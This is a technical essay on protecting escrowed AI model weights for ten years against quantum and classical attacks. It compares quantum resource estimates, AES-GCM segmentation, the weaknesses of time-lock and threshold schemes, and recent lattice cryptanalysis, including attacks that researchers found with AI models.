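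The smallest of these designs that could break RSA-2048 within days comes from the French company Alice & Bob. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that 22,593 of the company's "cat" qubits could do it in 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that strongly suppress bit-flips, one of the two basic kinds of error, so the machine mainly has to correct the other kind. The estimate assumes that a qubit would go about 100 years between bit-flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval were about an hour, the machine would need roughly 45,000 qubits.

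| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Runtime for one key | Assumed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million, superconducting | 8 hours | 0.1% |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million, superconducting | Under a week | 0.1% |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve (secp256k1) | Under 500,000, superconducting | 18 to 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Cain and colleagues, smallest | 256-bit curve (P-256) | About 10,000 atoms | About 3 years | About 0.1% |
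| Cain and colleagues, faster | 256-bit curve (P-256) | About 26,000 atoms | 10 days | About 0.1% |
| Cain and colleagues, faster | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 atoms | 97 days | About 0.1% |
| Häner and colleagues | 256-bit curve (secp256k1) | 19,397 ions | 25.7 days per attempt | 0.01% |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.14 days | 0.05% phase-flips, no bit-flips |

An escrow attacker has years, so the slow machines in the table are nearly as dangerous to the escrow as the fast ones, and they need far fewer qubits. The difference between minutes and weeks matters much more for cryptocurrencies, because a thief may have to forge a payment before the network confirms a real one.

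The five-of-nine rule adds little protection. If each custodian has a separate key, the attacker must break five keys instead of one. Breaking all five would take under two hours on Google's machine and 50 days on the 26,000-atom one. The rule helps much only on the smallest machine, where five keys at three years each would take fifteen years. Even then, the attacker could use several machines at once or wait for a better one. The cost would not be prohibitive either. At $1,000 an hour, the illustrative price in *Quantum computers will not be that different*, five week-long runs would cost about $840,000.

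### The machines that exist

Google's Willow chip has 105 physical qubits, IBM's Nighthawk has 120 and Quantinuum's ion-based Helios has 98. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array, but they haven't yet computed with it. Cain and colleagues' estimate assumes that each round of error checking takes one millisecond. In the largest error-corrected atom experiments they cite, which used up to about 500 atoms, each round took several milliseconds.

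Error rates are falling quickly. In October, Quantinuum reported about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds in a test of Helios's memory, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. Comparable tests of Willow had given 772 per million. UA.News' *Quantinuum claims quantum error correction record* adds that each step up in the size of the code reduced errors about twelvefold, though the paper had not been peer reviewed. IonQ's design needs its memory to fail only about once in 10^11 rounds, roughly 500,000 times less often than Helios's. Six more steps would reach that rate if the twelvefold improvement continued, but each would need more ions, and nobody has shown that the trend holds that far.

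Keeping information intact is easier than computing with it. IBM has run experiments with up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard operations", according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026). The US Energy Department is running a competition to reach 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by late 2028. OKDIARIO's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits* notes that neither IBM nor its partner laboratory defines a hard operation precisely. If a hard operation is roughly a Toffoli gate, IonQ's circuit needs about 400 times as many as the 2028 target and about 90,000 times as many as IBM's experiments.

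During a long quantum computation, an ordinary computer must also work out which errors have occurred. On 2 December, Quantinuum (2026) described a small error-corrected computation on Helios in which graphics chips identified errors fast enough to guide each next step.

### How soon?

The earliest dates come from companies that sell quantum computers. IonQ plans to reach 10,000 physical qubits in 2027 and 20,000 in 2028, and its chief executive said in 2025 that the expected date for a cryptographically relevant machine was moving from the 2030s into the 2020s. Quantinuum plans a fully fault-tolerant computer, Apollo, for 2029, but a fault-tolerant computer may still be too small to break RSA. Google has not published a date for a machine that could do so, though it aims to move its own major systems to post-quantum encryption by 2029.

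There are good reasons to doubt the 2028 date. IonQ's design assumes one error in 10,000 two-qubit gates. The company has achieved this with only two ions, and the machine would have to sustain it across 19,397 ions for 26 days. The independent analysis of the design finds that at 1.5 errors per 10,000, memory failure alone would ruin up to 89 per cent of attempts. The memory was never simulated at the assumed error rate, because that would have taken too long. Its performance was instead extrapolated from a curve fitted to higher error rates. In its roadmap, IonQ promises a logical error rate below 10^−7, which is far short of the 10^−11 in the design. The design is also a single continuous device, while IonQ has described its 2028 system as two linked chips. As of September, the company had not disclosed error rates for the prototypes of its next product line, according to The Quantum Insider's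 *IonQ Uses Investor Day to Detail Superion Roadmap*. IonQ also sells post-quantum security products, and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day it published the estimate, though it made other announcements that day.

Sceptics also point to the factoring record. As of April 2026, the largest number factored by running Shor's algorithm on a quantum device was still 15, according to IonQ's own paper, *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing with Trapped Ions* (Tripier, Chung and colleagues, 2026). So little progress on factoring after thirty years of work might suggest that the threat is remote.

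However, the record would look much the same shortly before a breakthrough as it does now. Tripier and colleagues estimate that their general-purpose design would need about 13,000 ions to factor a 30-bit number, which a phone can do instantly. Five months later, their company estimated that a machine redesigned to attack a 256-bit elliptic curve would need only 50% more ions. Almost all the difficulty is in making error correction work at scale, and once that is solved, the step from toy problems to real keys may be short. A developer who waits for quantum computers to factor 50-bit and then 100-bit numbers may get very little warning. Google's researchers also caution against expecting gradual progress, because the field advances by overcoming particular obstacles to scaling.

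Outside experts are reluctant to give dates. Violaris says that feasibility is hard to judge because it depends on how difficult scaling proves to be. Pappalardo and colleagues, who have an interest in promoting their machine, say only that RSA-2048 will become a practical benchmark "in a few years". Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who did not take part in the Helios work, said in a statement quoted by Live Science that a scaled-up version could reach useful reliability with fewer than a million physical qubits. That is encouraging for the field, but such a machine could still be about 10,000 times the size of Helios.

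The wrapping on an escrow sealed in December 2026 will protect a harvested copy until release only if nobody has a capable quantum computer before the end of 2036, so an attack could come later than IonQ plans and still succeed. An attack by the end of 2030 seems unlikely, because several unproven steps would have to succeed almost on time. If the companies miss their 2028 targets, they will have had five years to recover by 2033 and eight by 2036. No published method turns these facts into a reliable probability, but it would be unwise to stake the weights on every one of these companies, and every government programme, failing for ten years.

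### Why the data key is safer

The 2 TB of weights are encrypted with AES, which has no known periodic structure that Shor's algorithm could exploit, but an attacker can still search for the key with Grover's algorithm. The quantum computer starts with all 2^256 possible keys in superposition, each with an amplitude of 2^−128. The chance of measuring a key is the square of its amplitude, so it starts at 2^−256. In each step, the computer tests every key against known data, such as the predictable opening of a model file, and reverses the sign of the correct key's amplitude. It then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which makes the correct key's amplitude slightly larger and the others slightly smaller.

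Each step initially adds about 2 × 2^−128 to the right key's amplitude. Bringing that amplitude close to 1 takes about 0.79 × 2^128 steps, compared with an average of 2^255 guesses on an ordinary computer. Grover's algorithm roughly halves the bits of security, from 256 to 128. The attack is less practical than this halving suggests, because the steps have to run one after another, with each working on the amplitudes the previous one produced. Each step also contains a full AES computation on error-corrected qubits. Even if a machine could finish a step every microsecond, the search would take about 8 × 10^24 years.

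Splitting the work among quantum computers helps much less than splitting it among ordinary ones. A million ordinary computers that divide the keys evenly finish a million times sooner, but a million quantum computers finish only a thousand times sooner, because the number of steps each one takes depends on the square root of the number of keys it searches. To complete the search in ten years at a microsecond per step, an attacker would need about 7 × 10^47 quantum computers. Żarski and colleagues cite an estimate of 6,681 logical qubits for each one, so the attacker would need more logical qubits than the Earth has atoms. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can search substantially faster without exploiting some structure in the cipher.

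Even a 128-bit data key would be hard to find this way. At a microsecond per step, one machine would need about 460,000 years, and a million machines would need about 460. The US standards agency NIST still approves AES-128, but several other agencies recommend AES-256 for long-term secrecy. The longer key adds only 16 bytes and makes encryption slightly slower, so an escrow has no good reason to use the shorter one.

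The larger uncertainty is whether someone will find exploitable structure in AES, which cryptographers have studied for more than 25 years. The best-known attack on full AES-256 that works against a single key, the biclique attack of 2011, takes about 2^254 operations, barely fewer than the 2^256 needed to try every key. A 2009 attack takes only about 2^100, but it requires data encrypted under several keys that differ in ways the attacker knows. An escrow that picks one data key at random gives the attacker no such data. This record does not prove that AES is secure, but it is much better evidence than exists for RSA's resistance to quantum computers, because a known quantum algorithm would break RSA on a large enough machine.

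### Encrypting 2 TB correctly

A careless developer could still make the AES layer fail without any advance in cryptanalysis. AES encrypts only 16 bytes at a time, so a longer file needs rules for applying it repeatedly. The usual choice is AES-GCM, which also adds a 16-byte tag that reveals any later change to the ciphertext. For each block, AES-GCM combines a nonce (a number used only once with each key) and a 32-bit counter that goes up by one every block. It encrypts each combination with AES to produce apparently random bits that mask the data.

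A 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion values. Each value covers 16 bytes and two are unavailable for data, so one message can hold at most 2^36 − 32 bytes, or about 64 GiB. If a program ignored the limit, the counter would start over and the same mask would cover two parts of the file. Anyone with the two ciphertexts could then combine them to cancel the mask and learn how the underlying data differ. An attacker who already knew one part, perhaps from an earlier published version of the model, could work out the other.

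The limit is about 68.7 billion bytes, so 2 TB needs at least 30 segments. Each segment must have its own nonce, and numbering them is the simplest method. Repeating a nonce would expose data just as overrunning the counter does, and could also let an attacker forge tags. The developer should include each segment's number and the total number of segments in the data the tags protect, so that nobody can reorder or remove segments unnoticed.

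Smaller segments are more practical for ten-year storage. A single damaged bit makes a segment's tag check fail, and replacing 1 GB from another custodian's copy is easier than replacing 64 GB. With 1 GB segments, the weights would need 2,000 segments and only 32 kilobytes of tags. AES can safely handle the total amount of data, which is 125 billion blocks. Under the standard mathematical bound, an attacker who doesn't break AES has an advantage of at most about 2 × 10^−17 in telling that much masked data from random noise.

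### The weakest layer

If the weights are correctly encrypted under AES-256, the public-key wrapping is the part of the escrow most exposed to a quantum computer. Encrypting the weights with a stronger cipher or splitting the data key into shares would not make up for this weakness.

Shor's algorithm would also let an attacker forge release orders signed with RSA or elliptic curves. The custodians can prevent this by moving to post-quantum signatures in time, since a forged order works only on a custodian that still accepts the old scheme. But a later switch can't protect a wrapped key that someone copied in 2026, so the choice of wrapping on the day of sealing matters more than any other cryptographic decision in the escrow.

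## Why do today's time-lock and threshold schemes fail against a quantum computer?

Time-lock encryption would enforce the escrow's release date, and threshold encryption would let the custodians share a private key. Working software exists for both, but nearly all of it relies on discrete logarithms or factoring being hard to compute. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems and so skip the delay or bypass the custodians.

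### How a time-lock uses pairings

The easiest time-lock for an escrow to adopt today is tlock, which relies on the League of Entropy, a network of companies, universities and foundations that run a program called drand. At fixed intervals, they jointly sign the number of the current round. Each round happens at a known time, so the network works as a public clock. When Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler described the scheme in *tlock*, the network had 23 nodes, any 13 of which could together produce a signature.

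The tlock scheme uses each signature as a decryption key. It adapts a form of identity-based encryption that Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published in 2001. In identity-based encryption, any string of text, such as an e-mail address, can serve as a public key, and an authority with a master secret computes the matching private key. In tlock, the string is a future round number and the network is the authority.

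Let *G* be a fixed point on an elliptic curve and *s* the master secret, a random number. The network publishes *P* = *sG*, which means *G* added to itself *s* times. Recovering *s* from *P* is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. A public hash function *H* turns the round number ρ into another point, *H*(ρ). When the round arrives, the nodes publish

π = *sH*(ρ),

which is both their signature on the round number and the decryption key for that round.

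The developer has to encrypt to round ρ years before π exists, and a pairing makes this possible. A pairing *e* takes two points, *X* and *Y*, and returns an element of a finite field. It also turns multipliers into exponents, so that *e*(*aX*, *bY*) = *e*(*X*, *Y*)^(*ab*). The developer picks a random number *r*, puts *rG* in the ciphertext, and masks the data key with a value derived from *e*(*P*, *H*(ρ))^*r*. Once π is public, anyone with the ciphertext can compute the same value, because

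*e*(*rG*, π) = *e*(*rG*, *sH*(ρ)) = *e*(*G*, *H*(ρ))^(*rs*) = *e*(*P*, *H*(ρ))^*r*.

Before the round, an attacker has *rG*, *sG* and *H*(ρ) but neither *r* nor *s*, and nobody knows a practical way to compute the mask from those three points on an ordinary computer. Locking a key takes about two milliseconds on a desktop processor. The software encrypts the file itself with an ordinary symmetric cipher, so it could handle 2 TB of weights without difficulty.

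After the round, anyone who has the ciphertext can open it. An escrow for named parties therefore needs a second layer, and Gailly and colleagues suggest encrypting the message to the intended recipient before time-locking it. If that second layer were post-quantum, breaking the time-lock would not help an outsider. But a beneficiary who broke it could still open the weights early, which the time-lock was meant to prevent.

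### One discrete logarithm opens every round

An attacker with a capable quantum computer can use Shor's algorithm to find *s* from the public values *G* and *P*. Multiplying *H*(ρ) by *s* then gives the decryption key for any round. drand's newer networks sign a round every three seconds, so an escrow sealed for ten years would open after about 105 million rounds. The attacker could compute the key for the last round immediately, along with the keys for everything others have locked with the same network. Gailly and colleagues also suggest that a network could sign a description of a condition instead of a round number. This would suit an escrow that opens when a supplier withdraws its service, but the attacker could use *s* to sign that description too.

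Adding custodians does not make a threshold network harder for a quantum computer to break, because the network has a single public key regardless of how many nodes it has. The nodes generate *s* jointly and each holds a share, so the whole number never exists on one machine. This protects the key from a minority of dishonest nodes, but not from an attacker who breaks the public key. Nine separately wrapped shares, with five needed for recovery, would at least make the attacker break five keys.

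Replacing the custodians does not help either. According to a 2023 talk by Gailly and colleagues, the network can give new shares to a changed membership without changing the group's public key. The key has to stay the same because otherwise nobody could open the messages already locked to future rounds.

A version of drand introduced in February 2023 does not make the attack harder. A pairing uses two groups of points, and coordinates in the second are twice as long as in the first. The new version puts signatures in the first group, which halves their size to 48 bytes, and the public key in the second. Computing a discrete logarithm in the second group would take a larger quantum computer, but the attacker can use any past signature instead of the public key. Both *H*(ρ) and the signature *sH*(ρ) are public and lie in the first group, and the discrete logarithm of *sH*(ρ) to the base *H*(ρ)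 is the same *s* as for the public key.

An attacker may not need a quantum computer to open the escrow. Babbush and colleagues use the term "on-setup" for attacks in which one quantum computation on a protocol's fixed public values produces a secret that ordinary computers can then reuse. Their examples come from blockchains, but drand's public key has the same weakness. Anyone who computed drand's 32-byte master secret could sell or publish it. The Filecoin storage network uses drand's output to choose which participants create new blocks, so someone who wanted to cheat Filecoin could expose the escrow without knowing it existed.

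### How large a machine the attack needs

drand uses a curve called BLS12-381, and a limited search found no published estimate of the quantum computer needed to break it. Babbush and colleagues did not make a rigorous estimate either. They expect the curve to need a "somewhat larger" machine than Bitcoin's, because its coordinates take 381 bits instead of 256, but still one within reach of the first machines that can break 256-bit curves.

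*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, June 2026) includes an open circuit design for general 256-bit primes that needs about 1,200 logical qubits and 106 million Toffoli gates. The qubit count grows roughly in proportion to the length of the coordinates, and the gate count for each point addition grows with the square of that length. The number of point additions stays at 28 because it depends on the size of the group, about 2^255 for BLS12-381. Scaling to that curve's 381-bit coordinates gives a rough estimate of 1,770 logical qubits and 230 million Toffoli gates. At the speed Google assumed for Bitcoin's curve, the attack would take just under an hour.

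These are extrapolations, and a circuit designed for BLS12-381 could need more or less. Estimates for elliptic curves have mostly fallen. The formula in *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* gives an upper limit of 3,457 qubits for 381 bits, about twice the figure above. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a design for Bitcoin's curve with 39.3 million Toffoli gates, compared with the 70 million that Google announced in March. It then divides the attack into 102 shorter runs of 11.9 million gates each. This increases the total work but tolerates a higher error rate per gate, which suits an attacker who can wait.

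### What drand's developers promise

Gailly and colleagues acknowledge that a quantum computer would "completely compromise all encrypted data" locked with their scheme. In May 2023, after Kudelski Security had reviewed the code, drand repeated in its *Security Assessment of our tlock scheme* that neither the signatures nor the identity-based encryption resists quantum attack. It considered a machine that could break them unlikely within five to ten years, and told users to expect security for "at least 5 years". Kudelski found nine problems, one of them serious, but none would have exposed data that was already encrypted, and drand fixed them all.

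Five years from May 2023 ends in May 2028, about 17 months after the developer seals the example escrow and more than eight years before its release. Even ten years would end in 2033, still before the release. This reading may be too harsh, because drand gave a minimum, and a forecast made today could start from today. But even five years counted from the day of sealing would cover only half the term.

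Forecasts of when a capable machine will arrive do not fill this gap. In *Quantum Horizon*, Gershteyn and Alber (2026) combine expert surveys with hardware trends and put the chance at about one in six by 2035. The estimate ranges from 8 to 24 per cent depending on how heavily the surveys count, and they caution against treating it as a hard result. That risk might be acceptable for a sealed auction bid that matters for a week, but it is high for AI weights, because nobody could undo their early release.

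drand's current documentation gives no number of years. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, no quantum-resistant scheme of this type is in widespread use. The same page warns that the members would delete their keys if the League of Entropy shut down. An escrow locked to a later round would then stay closed until a quantum computer recovered *s*. The network has run since August 2020, and the example escrow needs it to keep going until the end of 2036. A beneficiary who relied on it alone could lose the weights because some volunteers stopped running a service.

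### Ordinary computers have also gained on pairing curves

Pairings give attackers with ordinary computers a second way to find *s*. Pairing *P* with any suitable point *Y* gives *e*(*G*, *Y*)^*s*, which turns the discrete logarithm on the curve into one in a finite field. For BLS12-381, elements of that field are 12 × 381 = 4,572 bits long.

On a well-chosen curve, the best known attack for an ordinary computer takes about as many steps as the square root of the group's size, or roughly 2^127 for BLS12-381. In a finite field, the attacker can use the number field sieve, which is in the same family of methods as the best attacks on RSA. The sieve collects a vast number of equations between elements that break down into small factors, then solves them together. A pairing curve is only as secure as the easier of the two problems, so its designers must make the field large enough to resist the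 sieve.

Cryptographers underestimated how large the fields used in pairings need to be. Before 2016, they usually rated a popular pairing curve with 254-bit coordinates at about 128 bits of security. Its field had 12 × 254 = 3,048 bits, close to the size of an RSA key with 128-bit security. In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster sieve, which exploits the fact that the 12 in the field's construction is not prime. The special form of the primes used in pairing curves helps the attacker further. Later estimates put the curve at about 100 bits, which reduces the computation needed for an attack by a factor of roughly 270 million. Ethereum still supports this curve under the name alt_bn128.

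Cryptographers designed BLS12-381 in 2017 with a larger field to restore the security margin, and published ratings of its security now range from about 117 to 126 bits. Even 2^117 operations would take about five billion years at a billion billion operations per second, so known classical attacks are not a practical threat to drand. But better mathematics alone cut the older curve's rating by more than a fifth, and the lower rating also applies to files locked with that curve before 2016.

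### Factoring removes the delay from a time-lock puzzle

The older kind of time-lock, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, needs no network. It is a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing to solve. The developer picks two secret primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N*, a starting number *a* and a number of steps *t*. To unmask the data key, someone has to compute *a*^(2^*t*) modulo *N* by starting with *a* and repeatedly squaring and taking the remainder, *t* times in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do little to speed it up. At one squaring per microsecond, a ten-year delay needs *t* to be about 3.2 × 10^14.

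Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can get the same number without waiting:

*k* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1)

*a*^(2^*t*) ≡ *a*^*k* (mod *N*)

The second line holds because raising *a* to the power (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*, provided that *a* shares no factor with *N*. Only the exponent's remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) therefore matters. For example, with *N* = 7 × 11 = 77, *a* = 2 and *t* = 10, the slow method squares ten times and gives 16. The shortcut divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves 4, and 2^4 is also 16. For the ten-year puzzle with a 2,048-bit *N*, the two lines take a few thousand multiplications, or a few milliseconds at the same speed.

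The developer uses this shortcut to create the puzzle, since otherwise sealing the escrow would take as long as opening it. A quantum attacker could use it too after factoring *N*, which would take less than a week on Gidney's 2025 design. Unlike in tlock, each puzzle can have its own modulus, so factoring one *N* opens only the puzzles that use it.

Time-lock puzzles have also been unreliable at enforcing a set delay against ordinary computers. Gailly and colleagues recount that in 1999 Rivest published a puzzle he expected to take 35 years to solve. Two independent efforts solved it in 2019, one with 3.5 years of squaring on a single processor core and the other with two months on specialised hardware. The delay also starts only when somebody begins computing. The beneficiary would have to start at the deposit and run a machine for ten years, and a thief with faster hardware would finish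 first.

### What threshold encryption publishes

Splitting a key into shares does not have this weakness, because even a quantum computer can get no information about the key from four of the nine shares. Practical systems are exposed because of other values they publish alongside the shares.

Suppose the custodians share a private key *s* and publish *P* = *sG*. In threshold ElGamal, a common scheme, the developer picks a random *r*, puts *rG* in the ciphertext and masks the data key with a value derived from *rP*. To unwrap the data key, each custodian multiplies *rG* by its own share of *s*. Any five of the results combine into *s*(*rG*), which equals *rP*. An attacker who has computed *s* from *P* can compute *s*(*rG*) without the custodians. The network in tlock also publishes a separate public key for each node's share, so that others can check what the node contributes. A quantum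 attacker could also recover *s* from those keys, but attacking *P* directly takes less work. Threshold RSA fails in the same way if the attacker factors the modulus.

In 2006 Michael Rabin and Christopher Thorpe proposed a time-release service built on threshold ElGamal. Its operators would publish a public key for each future date and reveal the matching private key on that day. Breaking one key would expose only the messages locked to its date, which limits the damage better than tlock does. But an escrow with a single release date still depends on a single key, and Gailly and colleagues knew of no one who had deployed the service.

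A developer may publish *sG* even when nobody needs a public key. If the developer splits the data key itself, the nine custodians have no way to tell whether their shares are consistent. A mistake or a deception at the deposit might come to light only in 2036, when different groups of five would reconstruct different keys. Paul Feldman's scheme of 1987 lets the custodians check their shares at the start. With the data key *s* as the constant term, the developer's polynomial is

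*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴.

The developer publishes *sG*, *a*₁*G*, *a*₂*G*, *a*₃*G* and *a*₄*G*, which cryptographers call commitments. Custodian number *i* holds the share *f*(*i*) and checks that

*f*(*i*)*G* = *sG* + *i*(*a*₁*G*) + *i*²(*a*₂*G*) + *i*³(*a*₃*G*) + *i*⁴(*a*₄*G*).

The Feldman commitments reveal nothing useful about a random 256-bit key to an attacker with an ordinary computer, but a quantum computer can recover the data key from the first commitment, *sG*, by computing its discrete logarithm. With that key and the encrypted weights, the attacker doesn't need the shares, so it doesn't matter how the developer protected them. A developer could easily encrypt all nine shares with a post-quantum scheme but leave the old commitments in the deposit file, which would still expose the data key to a quantum computer.

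### When Pedersen commitments help

Torben Pedersen's scheme of 1991 keeps the check but hides the key. It uses a second public point *J* = *jG*, chosen so that nobody knows *j*. Instead of *sG*, the developer publishes

*C* = *sG* + *bJ*,

where *b* is a fresh random number. An attacker who computes *j* still can't recover *s*. For any other candidate *s*′, there is exactly one *b*′ that gives the same *C*, namely *b*′ = *b* + (*s* − *s*′)/*j*, with the division done modulo the size of the group. Every candidate therefore fits the published value equally well. The developer masks the other four coefficients in the same way, and each custodian receives a second share, made from the masking numbers, to use in the check.

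Babbush and colleagues explain that a quantum attack on Pedersen commitments lets someone substitute another value that passes the check, but does not expose the hidden value. Someone who knows *j* can make a false share that looks valid. This doesn't help an attacker read a copy harvested in 2026, and the custodians' check at deposit remains good if nobody could compute *j* at the time.

A custodian with access to a quantum computer could submit a false share at the opening to spoil the recovery. The beneficiary can still recover the key as long as five of the nine shares are genuine. There are only 126 possible sets of five, and the beneficiary can test the key from each set against the AES-GCM tag on the first segment of the weights. With 1 GB segments checked at 1 GB per second, the whole search would take about two minutes.

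Pedersen commitments protect the key only if the developer doesn't expose it elsewhere. The masking numbers have to be random and secret, because an attacker who guesses *b* can subtract *bJ* from *C* to get *sG*. The commitments also don't help if the developer encrypts the shares with RSA to send them, because a quantum attacker can recover the shares.

Pedersen commitments also can't protect a scheme that needs a public key. In drand's documentation, Pedersen's name refers to a different tool, a protocol for generating a joint key, which ends with the nodes publishing *sG*. Any discrete-logarithm threshold scheme has to publish that value because people need it to encrypt. Pedersen commitments therefore suit an escrow in which the developer splits the data key directly and delivers the shares through a channel that a quantum computer cannot break. They don't protect an escrow in which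 the custodians share an ElGamal private key, however carefully they generated it.

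## Could new mathematics, some of it found by AI, break the post-quantum replacements?

An escrow that needs encryption no quantum computer can break will normally use ML-KEM, the main post-quantum standard for key wrapping. NIST published it in 2024 together with ML-DSA, a standard for signatures. Both rely on lattice problems, which lack the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm detects, but nobody has proved that these problems are hard. In 2026 AI models began to produce new results about them, and on 2 December the US government warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption already in use.

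### Equations with small errors

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are both built on learning with errors, a problem that Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Ngo, in *A quasi-poly. time quantum algorithm for EDCP over power-of-two moduli*, gives a small example in arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Someone picks two secret numbers, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and publishes three equations:

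5*s*₁ + 2*s*₂ = 5

*s*₁ − 3*s*₂ = 4

4*s*₁ + 7*s*₂ = 7

Ordinary algebra gives *s*₁ = 2 and *s*₂ = 3. In the harder version, the secret is the same, but the publisher adds errors of 1, 0 and −1 and keeps them private, so the right-hand sides become 6, 4 and 6. The usual method of solving equations like these is to multiply them by constants and subtract one from another until a single unknown remains. This also multiplies and combines the errors, which soon grow as large as the modulus and hide the answer. With two unknowns, an attacker can try all 121 pairs and would need only a few more equations to identify the right one. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, has 512 unknowns and works modulo 3,329.

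In general, the publisher chooses a secret list of numbers *s* and releases many pairs (*a*, *b*), where *a* is a random list of coefficients and

*b* = ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ + *e* (mod *q*).

Here ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and *e* is a small random error. The attacker has to find *s*.

The noisy equations are a custodian's public key. To send a bit, the developer combines them using small random multipliers, adds a little more noise, and then adds either 0 or about half of *q*. The custodian knows *s*, so it can subtract the secret part and see whether the remainder is close to 0 or to half of *q*. Anyone else sees numbers that look random. The possible error-free right-hand sides form a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the attacker has to find the grid point nearest to the published, noisy one.

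The reasons to trust this problem are partly theoretical and partly empirical. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) explains that a method for solving random instances would also solve certain lattice problems in their hardest cases. Decades of work had also produced no quantum algorithm that meaningfully beats the classical ones.

### What the structure adds

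Plain learning with errors needs a lot of data. For 512 unknowns, a square table of coefficients has 262,144 entries. ML-KEM makes the table repetitive, so that a much shorter list determines it. In the simplest case, two numbers *a* and *b* fill a two-by-two block:

| | |
|---|---|
| *a* | −*b* |
| *b* | *a* |

In ML-KEM, 256 numbers fill a block of 256 by 256 in a similar way. The rule comes from multiplying polynomials and replacing *x*^256 with −1. ML-KEM-512 arranges four such blocks two by two, so 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 entries. Cryptographers call the block size the degree, *n*, and the number of blocks along each side the rank, *k*. The rank is 2 in ML-KEM-512, 3 in ML-KEM-768 and 4 in ML-KEM-1024, while *n* is always 256.

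This is Module-LWE, the structured form of learning with errors. It makes keys about ten times smaller but narrows the theoretical guarantee. According to *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of what would survive a quantum break of a related problem, the worst-case problems behind Module-LWE are themselves about structured lattices. An algorithm that exploits this structure could therefore undermine both the scheme and its guarantee without affecting unstructured lattices.

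### How post-quantum schemes have failed

Researchers broke two well-regarded post-quantum schemes in 2022 using ordinary computers. In February, Ward Beullens showed how to recover a signing key for the smallest version of Rainbow, one of NIST's three finalists for signatures, in about 53 hours on a laptop. In July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of SIKE, a key-wrapping scheme, in about an hour on one processor core. NIST had advanced SIKE to a further round of its competition only weeks earlier. Escrowed weights whose key was wrapped with SIKE in June would have been readable by August.

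Rainbow's design was 17 years old when it was broken, and learning with errors is now 21, so age alone is weak evidence of security, though far more people have attacked lattices than ever attacked Rainbow. SIKE's security collapsed suddenly when Castryck and Decru used a 1997 theorem that specialists in the scheme had overlooked. An estimate of SIKE's remaining life based on the best attack known in early July would have been useless by August.

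Claims to have broken lattice problems have so far not held up as well as the attacks on Rainbow and SIKE. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024), announced on 10 April 2024, described a quantum algorithm that would solve learning with errors in polynomial time when the errors are smaller, relative to the modulus, than those in ML-KEM. Schneier on Security's *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) cautioned that the paper had not been peer-reviewed and that nobody could test a quantum algorithm of this kind. Eight days after the announcement, two readers independently found an error in the ninth step, and Chen said he could not repair it.

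Another such claim appeared in a preprint on 6 August 2026, according to *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026). *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) claimed a result that would also have solved learning with errors. By 15 August, three researchers from Google and MIT had proved that the algorithm discards information it needs, so no repair to the proof could make it work, according to an update to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

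Both false alarms ended within ten days because the papers were public and experts dropped other work to read them. That is reassuring about published claims, but not about an attack that its discoverer keeps secret. Castryck and Decru could show that their attack worked by running a program, but today experts can check a quantum attack on lattices only by reading the argument.

### AI models take up cryptanalysis

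In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. The more serious one weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK was the only lattice-based design among the nine candidates in the third round of NIST's search for additional signatures, and that the model did most of the research itself. The other attack was on a version of AES shortened to seven rounds of scrambling, and was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). That speedup removes eight to ten bits of security from the shortened version, which nobody uses. The attack doesn't extend to AES-256, which protects the escrowed weights and has 14 rounds.

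How Anthropic found the attacks matters more to an escrow than the attacks do. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) concludes that models can now understand published attacks, combine them into new ones and extend them, apparently without detailed human help. Checking the results has become the bottleneck, and Anthropic's researchers spent weeks on it. The blog mentions $100,000 in passing as the sort of budget involved, which many attackers could afford. An attacker who wants to read a stolen file can also skip most of the checking by running the attack and seeing whether it produces the data key.

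### The November attack on structured lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, published its own analysis the same day. Anthropic had given several members the results two weeks earlier.

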